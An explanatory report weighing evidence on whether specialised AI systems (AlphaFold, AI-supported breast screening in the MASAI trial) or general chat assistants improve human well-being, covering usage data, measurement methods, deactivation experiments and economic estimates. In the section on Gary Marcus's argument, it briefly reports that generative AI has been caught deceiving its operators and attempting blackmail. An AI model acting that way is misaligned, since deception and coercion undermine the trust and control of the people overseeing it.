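# Does AI improve human well-being? The evidence on specialised systems and general assistants

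## What the question asks and how well-being is measured

This report asks whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes people's lives better. It covers two kinds of AI, which researchers have mostly studied separately. Specialised systems are trained or engineered for one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, reading a mammogram or forecasting the weather. General assistants are chatbots or agents that companies offer to the public for any task. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

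Specialised systems have a better reputation than general assistants. Two of the scientists behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and AI-supported breast screening performed well in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. General assistants are widely used, and ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

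Opinion is divided on what those people get out of it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), the survey's own write-up, shows that younger adults were largely pessimistic too. The survey collected opinions about chatbot users in general and did not measure chatbots' effects, and about four in ten respondents took neither side on loneliness. Users keep coming back, however, and economists who estimate the dollar value of what they get arrive at a large sum.

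### Two meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" AI can mean two things, and people mix them up when they conclude that narrow AI does good and general AI doesn't, or doesn't clearly.

A system is narrow by training if engineers fitted it to one kind of input and one kind of output. AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein's sequence and predicts its structure. It cannot draft an email. A system is narrow by use if somebody has restricted what people do with it, even if it could do more. Most tutoring chatbots work this way. An algebra tutor, for example, may run on a general language model that could also write poems and plan holidays but has instructions to stick to algebra. A general model with such instructions and restrictions is a purpose-built chatbot.

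AlphaFold is narrow in both senses, and the tutor only in the second. Machine translation is the reverse of the tutor, because engineers can train a model only to translate and people will then use it on menus, tenancy agreements and love letters. ChatGPT for Clinicians is one of the cases in between. It is a general assistant packaged for one profession, so its audience is narrow but its underlying model is not. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), it has offered eligible US users a plug-in with nine apps for searching public healthcare sources since September 2026.

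Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company, have a fairly narrow use, but their benefit is among the most contested in the field. US legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), which deals with companionship in particular. So confining a chatbot to one purpose can't be enough to make it beneficial, and the purpose itself must matter.

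If specialised systems do more good because of their training, say because a model fitted to one well-measured task makes fewer mistakes, then a general model with a tutoring prompt won't have the same advantage. But it might have nearly all of it if the advantage comes from how specialised systems are used, with a clear goal, a professional who checks the output, and little room for misuse. Comparing AlphaFold with ChatGPT can't show which explanation is right, because the two products differ in their training, their uses and their users.

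### Three measures of well-being

"Well-being" needs the same care. Researchers measure it in three main ways, and the choice can decide the answer.

Subjective well-being is how people rate their own lives and feelings. A common measure of life satisfaction is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7. On the simpler Cantril ladder, respondents rate their life from 0, the worst possible, to 10, the best possible. Researchers often measure mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a list of twenty feelings such as "nervous" or "enthusiastic", and loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Such scales are appealing because people judge their own lives, but they have two weaknesses: people adapt to their circumstances, and participants in an experiment usually know which group they are in and may answer accordingly.

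Economists tend to prefer consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $50 a month for an assistant and the subscription costs $20, the surplus is $30. Gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up a country's output at market prices, largely misses this $30, and it misses even more when the product is free. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that GDP can also rise after an accident or a flood, because people spend money on repairs.

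To estimate surplus, they ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product for a set time. A survey might ask whether someone would give up every AI tool for a month for $10, or for $100. If the person in the earlier example gives up the assistant, she also stops paying the $20, so a payment of $30 leaves her exactly as well off as before, and her answer gives the surplus directly. Multiplying the average answer by the number of users gives a national figure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab team found an average well above the median, which suggests that a small group of users benefits much more than the typical user.

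Consumer surplus is based on users' own valuation of a product, so it counts a habit as a benefit even if the user would be better off without it. It also leaves out effects on other people, such as a friend whom the user no longer calls for advice.

Objective outcomes are things an outsider can check, such as health, income and free time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) measured free time from the browsing records of US home computers, sorting websites into leisure and productive ones. This method doesn't rely on people's memories or their judgments of their own lives, but it leaves out phones and everything that happens offline. Whether another hour of leisure browsing makes a life better is also still a matter of judgment. The three economists think it does, on the usual assumption that people spend spare time on what they like.

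Economic and psychological measures of well-being can give opposite results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, so a consumer-surplus calculation would count the two weeks as a loss of up to $80 for each of them. Yet their loneliness scores improved slightly, while their mood and working time didn't change significantly. An economist and a psychologist could therefore disagree about whether the assistant had been good for these people without either making a mistake. One interpretation is that AI use displaces something else of value. Some participants reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Users who don't notice this displacement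 won't account for it when deciding how much money they would accept to stop.

Trials of specialised systems mostly count objective outcomes such as cancers found, while studies of assistants mostly measure mood, loneliness or dollars. This may explain part of the difference in their reputations. If researchers judged breast screening by the measures they use for chatbots, even a life-saving improvement in how radiologists read the images might appear to have no effect. Screening finds cancer in well under one woman in a hundred, so the improvement would hardly change the average life satisfaction of the women screened.

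### What people use general assistants for

Any effect of an assistant has to come through what people do with it. The standard reference, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to classify a large sample of messages without any human reading them. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information accounted for nearly 80% of use. The economist David Deming, a co-author, gave a finer breakdown in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, in his newsletter forklightning. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages. It includes how-to advice, health and fitness questions, and tutoring, and tutoring alone made up 10.2% of messages. Writing made up 28.1%, more than half of it editing or translating text the user supplied. Seeking information, the category closest to web search, made up 21.3%, and computer programming only 4.2%.

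Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Deming contrasted this with a much-discussed claim, based on posts in online forums, that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI.

OpenAI has since extended the count to September 2026, using a million messages a month from adults. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files:

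| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, whatever the topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

About one in five ChatGPT messages is now a request for information, roughly the same share as writing, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The figures cover only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. They also exclude people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, as Rijo notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). What people use AI for also depends a good deal on the product. On Claude.ai in February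 2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations and personal use 42%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Other counts of personal and emotional use are higher than the 1.9%. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations collected from an opt-in US panel between July 2025 and June 2026. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. A broader classifier, which also counts emotional support, puts health at 22%. Emotional support makes up a fifth of that, or about 4% of all conversations. According to Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, an internal OpenAI document that The New York Times obtained in November 2026 put requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations. Nearly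 half of those requests were about relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would make interpersonal advice about 7% of all conversations.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict each other, because some count messages, others count whole conversations, and the dates differ. The choice of categories matters most. A request for help with a boyfriend could count as a relationship question, a request for practical guidance or, if the user wants a text message drafted, a writing task. *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a clinical summary from epocrates, reports that most mental health use of chatbots looks like everyday emotional conversation rather than an explicit request for help, so estimates range from very rare to almost routine.

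Personal talk may make up a larger share of the total in lower- and middle-income countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026; not the OpenAI paper of the same title) gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55–64% in each country. Over about three years, the share of conversations in which users express themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. The volunteers all do paid micro-work online and two-thirds are men, so the figures don't represent the four countries as a whole.

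The share of messages is also a poor guide to how many people are involved. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by the time of the 2025 study, a figure in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million messages a day. In a US survey by The Washington Post and Elon University, 27% of respondents said they turn to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions, as Kim (2026) reports in the Korean news story *사람보다 네가 더 좋아*. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and asks it for recipes every evening would be included in the 27% but add very little to the 1.9%. Still, in all of these counts, most ChatGPT use is for ordinary things such as recipes, homework, emails, a rash or a broken boiler, so research that looks only at companionship will miss most of the ways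 assistants affect people, good or bad.

### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

Comparing the life satisfaction of users and non-users doesn't isolate the effect of assistants, because the two groups already differed before anyone used one. Blank and colleagues found that high-income and younger households took up ChatGPT substantially faster than poorer and older ones, and that the gap was still widening at the end of 2024.

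Comparing users with non-users can mislead. Suppose 100 richer people have an average life satisfaction of 7.5 out of 10, 100 poorer people have an average of 6.5, and chatbots have no effect. If 50 of the richer people and 20 of the poorer people use one, users average 7.2 and non-users 6.9. The chatbot seems to raise life satisfaction by a third of a point, but the difference is entirely due to income. The bias can also run the other way. If lonely people seek out chatbots for company, users will look lonelier than non-users even when the chatbot is helping them. Statisticians can adjust for factors the survey measured, such as income and age, but not for those it left out, such as a recent divorce.

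Random assignment deals with this. A randomised controlled trial assigns people at random to the treatment or a comparison group, so the groups differ in income, loneliness and divorces only by chance. Suppose 200 of 400 participants, chosen at random, are given an assistant for a month. If they average 6.9 on the ten-point scale at the end and the other 200 average 6.5, the difference is 0.4 points.

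Whether a 0.4-point effect is large depends on how much people's scores vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread; on many scales, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 2 points, the effect size is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2 SD. Because the unit is the same for any scale, researchers can compare an effect on loneliness with an effect on exam marks. As a rough guide, 0.1 SD is small, 0.3 SD modest and 0.8 SD large. An effect of 0.1 SD would raise a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.8 SD to about the 79th.

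The confidence interval shows how much of the result could be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 0.4-point difference runs from 0.01 to 0.79 points, or from almost zero to 0.4 SD. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect.) With 50 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.38 to 1.18 points. Because that range includes zero, the result would not be statistically significant. But the data would be compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of nearly 0.6 SD, so "no significant effect" in a small trial is weak evidence that the assistant has no effect.

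Real effects in this field tend to be small, so detecting them requires precise estimates. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD among 625 people, and their test result implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01. A trial that only compared two groups at the end would need about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer because they measured each participant before the experiment and several times during it, which removes much of the stable difference between people.

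Random assignment does not settle whom a result applies to. A trial that gives a chatbot to new users measures its effect only on new users. To study people who already use one, researchers need a deactivation experiment like Zhao's, in which they pay existing users to stop. When researchers cannot assign people at random, they may look for a natural experiment, an outside event that partly substitutes for random assignment, such as ChatGPT's sudden release in November 2022. Blank and colleagues used browsing records from 2021 to identify the households that stood to gain most from a chatbot, then followed what those households did after the release. The method assumes that, after adjusting for factors such as income and age, these households' habits would not have diverged from those of other households without ChatGPT, and no one can fully check that.

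All of these designs estimate averages, which can hide large changes in a few people. If well-being falls by one SD for one user in a hundred and doesn't change for the rest, the average falls by 0.01 SD. To detect that reliably, a simple trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group. Nobody has run a trial that large on chatbots, so the evidence on rare and serious harm has to come mainly from case reports and the companies' own records.

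## Why specialised tools are expected to do more good, and the replies

People argued that specialised systems do more good than general assistants well before there was much data on how either affects well-being. Demis Hassabis, the best-known holder of this view, has helped to build both. He co-founded DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and ran Google's work on Gemini until August 2026. He then became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

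In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He stood by the remark when the journalist Cleo Abram read it back to him in an April 2026 interview, transcribed by Versolexis. He would have liked the best scientists to work together on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a collaboration modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He would have accepted a delay of a decade or two in reaching it, because narrow systems like AlphaFold could have produced cures, energy sources and new materials in the meantime.

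Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a similar case in The New York Times in October 2025. In a version carried by The Straits Times, *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (Marcus, 2025), he urged the industry to focus on tools built for particular problems because they are often more effective. He also argued that such tools are safer, in a passage quoted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (Goforth, 2025). Researchers have caught generative AI deceiving its operators and attempting blackmail, and Marcus says AlphaFold and Waymo's driving system won't do this because they operate within much narrower limits.

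Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping version of this argument in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*. They object that a chatbot gives one authoritative-sounding answer and hides the alternatives, that relying on it weakens people's skills, and that it invites them to treat software as a friend. They argue that users of a task-specific tool still have to frame the problem and judge the result themselves.

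None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but together their points amount to something like this:

1. People agree on what a specialised system is for, such as finding tumours or predicting storms.
2. Somebody can check whether it succeeds.
3. Experts stand between the system and the public, and catch its mistakes.
4. The system can do little else, so there is little room for misuse.
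5. Therefore money and talent do more good when they go into specialised systems than when they go into general assistants.

### How well the premises hold

Specialised tools have agreed goals and checkable results partly because their developers choose problems that allow for them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, Hassabis listed three things he looks for in a problem: an enormous number of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all three. An average protein could take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures by experiment, and a prediction can be judged by how close it is to the real structure.

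Specialised AI has a good record partly because people chose suitable problems for it. Loneliness and quarrels with landlords have no score to maximise, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about what additional spending on specialised engineering would achieve for problems like those.

A specialised system can also have a clear goal that is a bad one. For example, engineers train the software that ranks posts on a social media site to predict what will keep people clicking, and they can check the result within hours. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, point out that many of the problems people now blame on AI existed before large language models.

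Ghosh and colleagues compare five classes of AI on nine kinds of harm. They associate general-purpose chatbots strongly with all nine and task-specific AI strongly with none. They consider three of the harms, including social harm and deepfakes, largely inapplicable to task-specific AI. These ratings are their own judgments, and their table doesn't cover benefits. Their examples of task-specific AI are AlphaFold and a weather model, FourCastNet. Social harm would have been harder to rule out if the examples had included a feed-ranking algorithm.

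Even a success that everyone can verify may be far from improving people's lives. Hassabis told Abram that only about 10% of drugs pass all the clinical stages, and that the drugs AlphaFold had helped with were at best still in trials. Isomorphic Labs planned to file its first application for a human trial by the end of 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

The premise that an expert can catch the tool's errors holds for AlphaFold and breast screening, but it fails for Waymo, one of Marcus's own two examples, because a driverless taxi has no expert on board. Meanwhile, a doctor who uses a general assistant to search the literature is the kind of intermediary the argument calls for. Expert supervision depends on how a company deploys a product, not on how engineers trained it. Supervision can also weaken over time, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that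 doctors may have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Ghosh and colleagues cite this work to argue that chatbots erode people's abilities, but AI for colonoscopies is a specialised system.

The premise about misuse is stronger. People can't use AlphaFold to make deepfakes, and they don't fall in love with it. Specialisation does less to prevent ordinary errors, as Marcus's own early research shows. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he recalled training a small neural network in 1998 to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and it failed systematically on odd ones. An AI system that reads mammograms could fail in a similar way on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

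Marcus's evidence that narrow tools are more effective is thin. He cites a finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that 95% of companies running AI pilots got little or no return, but company returns may differ from the benefit to users. The underlying report, *The GenAI Divide* (MIT NANDA, 2025), is also a problem for his case, because the tools that mostly failed to get beyond a pilot were task-specific. About 5% of organisations had put one into production, compared with about 40% for general chatbots. Those task-specific tools ran on generative AI, so the result doesn't apply to AlphaFold, but it doesn't support the idea that narrowing a product makes it work.

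### What general assistants can do that specialised tools can't

Hassabis himself gives part of the argument for general assistants. He told Abram that the early release of chatbots lets the public use technology only three to six months behind what the labs have, so society can adjust in small steps instead of facing one large shock. Millions of users also find flaws that in-house testing misses.

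For users, the main attraction of a general assistant is that it covers so many tasks. A specialised tool needs training data, engineers and enough customers to pay for them. Most requests to ChatGPT, such as those about a rash, an awkward email or a broken boiler, are too varied for anyone to build a tool for each. An assistant could be worse than a dedicated tool at every task and still do more good in total, because most of these tasks have no dedicated tool. Even Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversational interfaces benefit language learners, people who struggle with ordinary software and some people with disabilities.

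A related argument is that assistants give cheap advice to people who can't afford an expert. How much this helps them depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a landlord refuses to return a $300 deposit. On her own, the tenant has a 30% chance of getting it back, which is worth $90 on average. A lawyer would raise the chance to 90%, or $270, but charges $300, so she would lose money on average by hiring one. An assistant that raises the chance to 60% gives her an average of $180, twice what she would get on her own, even though its advice is much worse than the lawyer's.

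But suppose a free advice centre would have raised her chance to 80%, or $240, and she asks the chatbot because it's quicker. Then the chatbot costs her $60. The harm can be greater with medical questions, because a confident wrong answer may be more dangerous than no answer.

The people who most lack expertise may also not be the ones who use assistants, since Blank and colleagues found faster uptake in richer households. Cheap expertise is therefore more a possible benefit for poorer people than a demonstrated one.

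### Whether chatbots pay for scientific AI

Another defence of general assistants is that they support the specialised systems people admire. Chatbots bring in revenue that companies can spend on science, and the methods behind them are useful to scientists. If so, the two kinds of AI are not entirely in competition.

The evidence that chatbots fund specialised tools is mixed at best. AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so chatbot revenue can't have paid for it. It is also unclear whether AI products bring Google spare cash now. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that Google's revenue rose 24% to $120 billion in its July 2026 results. Record capital spending nevertheless pushed its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004. These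 figures cover the whole company, so they don't show what Gemini earns or costs, but they make it seem less likely that Gemini is subsidising Google's laboratories.

Companies that build scientific AI can also raise their own money. According to 澎湃新闻, Isomorphic Labs closed a $2.1 billion funding round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital in May 2026, bringing its outside capital to about $2.7 billion. The excitement over chatbots may have made investors more generous, though that's hard to establish.

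The argument is stronger on methods. In Hassabis's ideal plan, narrow systems would have used the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI. AlphaFold 2 did something like this. It relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer, a network that Google researchers had designed for language. Hassabis told Abram that general models like Gemini, in turn, now need the kind of search that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. General models have also begun to do scientific work themselves.

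However, Ghosh and colleagues argue that other kinds of AI become harder to pursue as capital and talent gather around chatbots, and Marcus complained to Communications of the ACM that investors want only language models. Talent does seem to be moving to chatbot companies. Albergotti reports that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, has left for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. At a Stanford event, Hassabis said he feared a race to the bottom among the leading labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Whether chatbots have helped or hindered scientific AI overall depends on where the same people and money would have gone without them, and there is no good estimate of that.

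### When people choose something that doesn't help them

The most direct argument for assistants is that people choose them. If people keep using a product, they presumably find it worth their time and money, and they know their own lives better than a researcher does. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. It has force for a product as popular as ChatGPT, but it can't be applied to most specialised systems, since hardly any woman chooses the software that reads her mammogram.

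Choice is good evidence of benefit when users soon find out whether the help worked. Someone who asks how to relight a boiler can see whether the advice worked, and will probably stop asking after three useless answers. Someone who asks about a worrying symptom or a contract clause may never learn that the answer was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues describe a habit that makes this worse, called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people notice a chatbot's mistakes in fields they know well but keep trusting it in fields they don't.

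They also doubt that people always adopt AI voluntarily. Some workplaces encourage "tokenmaxxing", which means using as much AI as possible whether or not it improves the work. When an employee uses a chatbot for that reason, we learn something about her employer's preferences but little about her own.

People can also keep choosing something that makes them slightly less happy. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) showed this for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among those who would do it for $102 or less, the economists paid one group to deactivate and compared them with a group they didn't pay (City AM, *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*). Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television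 alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 SD, a small improvement.

These people had demanded payment to stay off Facebook, but staying off it made them feel a little better. One explanation is that they had misjudged Facebook. If so, four weeks away should have reduced the payment they asked for, and it did fall by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

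Still, someone who wanted $100 before the experiment would, on that average, have wanted $86 after it, so people kept most of their valuation after living without the product. A month may have been too short to break the habit, or people may want things from Facebook that don't show up in their mood, such as news and invitations. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it casts doubt on consumer surplus as a measure of happiness without showing that users were wrong to want their accounts.

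Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found another way that people's choices can mislead about how much a product benefits them. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when the deactivation would also cover their fellow students, the students were willing to pay for it, on average $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. They used the apps partly because being the only one without them was worse. A standard survey of consumer surplus would therefore record a large benefit from products that many of these users would prefer nobody had.

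Nobody has fully reproduced either result for AI. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to the Facebook one, but the improvement was in loneliness, whereas the Facebook experiment improved a broad index of well-being. Nobody seems to have tested the collective trap for general assistants.

There is some reason to expect assistants to be less of a trap than social media, since a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't make life worse for a neighbour who uses a cookbook. A trap is easier to imagine where people compete. If every other applicant polishes a cover letter with AI, the one who doesn't looks careless, and once they all do it, employers learn no more about them than before. The same goes for coursework and for offices that count AI use. In such settings, people could reasonably use assistants and still wish they didn't exist. Ghosh and colleagues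 disclose that they used Claude and Gemini for brainstorming while writing their case against the dominance of chatbots, and by this reasoning they weren't inconsistent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, tried to put a number on what AI would add to the economy. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from a standard result known as Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is approximately:

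productivity gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu used other researchers' findings to estimate the share of tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on them. One group had estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, and another that automation would be worth its cost in about 23% of such cases, which gives an affected share of about 4.6% (0.20 × 0.23). Two early experiments with generative AI showed an average saving of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year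 figure to 0.53% because he expected AI to save less on harder tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

Many economists accept Acemoglu's formula but dispute his inputs. His figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often has to build a system for each job. A general assistant can take on a new task without that expense, so the share is likely to be higher. If it were 50%, and the saving were 50% of labour costs, the formula would give a gain of about 2.7%, four times his estimate. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the formula with a range of published inputs and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to productivity growth each year. Their middle estimate, 0.68 points a year, is roughly the gain Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade.

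Both experiments behind the 27% used AI from 2023 or earlier, and the systems have improved enormously since. Albergotti wrote in August 2026 that capabilities had reached astonishing levels but adoption had barely begun across the economy, partly because of high costs and a shortage of data centres. In Acemoglu's terms, the potential saving has grown much faster than the share of tasks where anyone achieves it.

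Others object that the formula counts only existing tasks getting cheaper, so it misses new products, unpaid use at home and faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu left out discovery because he doubted that it would affect the whole economy within ten years. The formula also misses benefits from specialised systems. If a type of medical scan accounts for 0.01% of GDP and AI halves its cost, the formula gives a gain of 0.005%, whether or not the AI also saves thousands of lives.

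Acemoglu thinks much larger gains are possible, but only if the industry changes direction. He wants AI that gives reliable information to workers such as nurses, teachers and electricians, and he thinks developers put too much effort into human-like conversation. This puts him close to Marcus and Hassabis, although an AI tool for electricians could well be a general model used for a narrow task.

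He also worked through a case in which AI raises GDP and makes people worse off. Some of the new tasks AI creates could be harmful, such as designing more manipulative feeds or advertisements, but they still raise GDP because companies earn money from them. To estimate the damage, he used the TikTok and Instagram experiment. Averaged over the two apps, a student wanted $53 to leave on their own but would have paid $19 for everyone to leave, so each dollar of apparent value came with about 36 cents of harm. If products like that added 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 0.36 × 2%, or about 0.72%.

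The calculation shows how far output and welfare can diverge, but the size of the gap depends entirely on a ratio taken from two social media apps. That ratio might be about right for an AI product that manipulates people into staying online, but it is probably far too pessimistic for an assistant that people mostly ask for recipes and help with emails. Such an assistant could well have a positive effect on welfare.

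## Trials and safety records of specialised systems in medicine, weather and transport

A specialised system can improve someone's life only if its prediction is accurate, somebody acts differently because of it, and that action leads to something people care about, such as a longer life or a better income. Developers usually measure accuracy first because doing so is quick and cheap. Measuring outcomes can take years and tens of thousands of people, so many studies stop before that step.

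### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), traced the effects of AI further than most trials do. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. The second reader finds a few cancers that the first misses, but breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. The trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

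*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman's images, once they were ready, to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara gave each examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after first looking at the images without the marks. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

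The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will check the image may look more carefully, so the trial measured the effect of the whole arrangement, not just the software.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women entered the trial, and the researchers later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the two-year follow-up.

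| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

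Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, but 76 more of the recalled women had cancer, so false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI, 765 without). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was the same in both groups.

### What the trial shows about missed cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so a good screening programme should have few of them.

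The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Gommers and colleagues could still call the trial a success because it was a non-inferiority trial. Such a trial is designed to rule out that a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. The MASAI team chose 20%, accepting the risk of some extra interval cancers in exchange for much less reading. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just under the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1 to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

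Many reports of the trial went further than this. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also credited AI with a 12% reduction, and The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, made the same claim without the number. The figure correctly describes the women in the trial, since 82 cases is 12% fewer than 93. But it isn't good evidence that AI will reduce interval cancers elsewhere, because a difference of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

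Reporters were more cautious about a similar result for a different technology. In October 2026, German researchers published a trial of 3D mammography in nearly 100,000 women. Cancers between screenings were 24% less common with 3D images, twice the reduction in MASAI. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) nevertheless stated at the start that the difference was not statistically significant.

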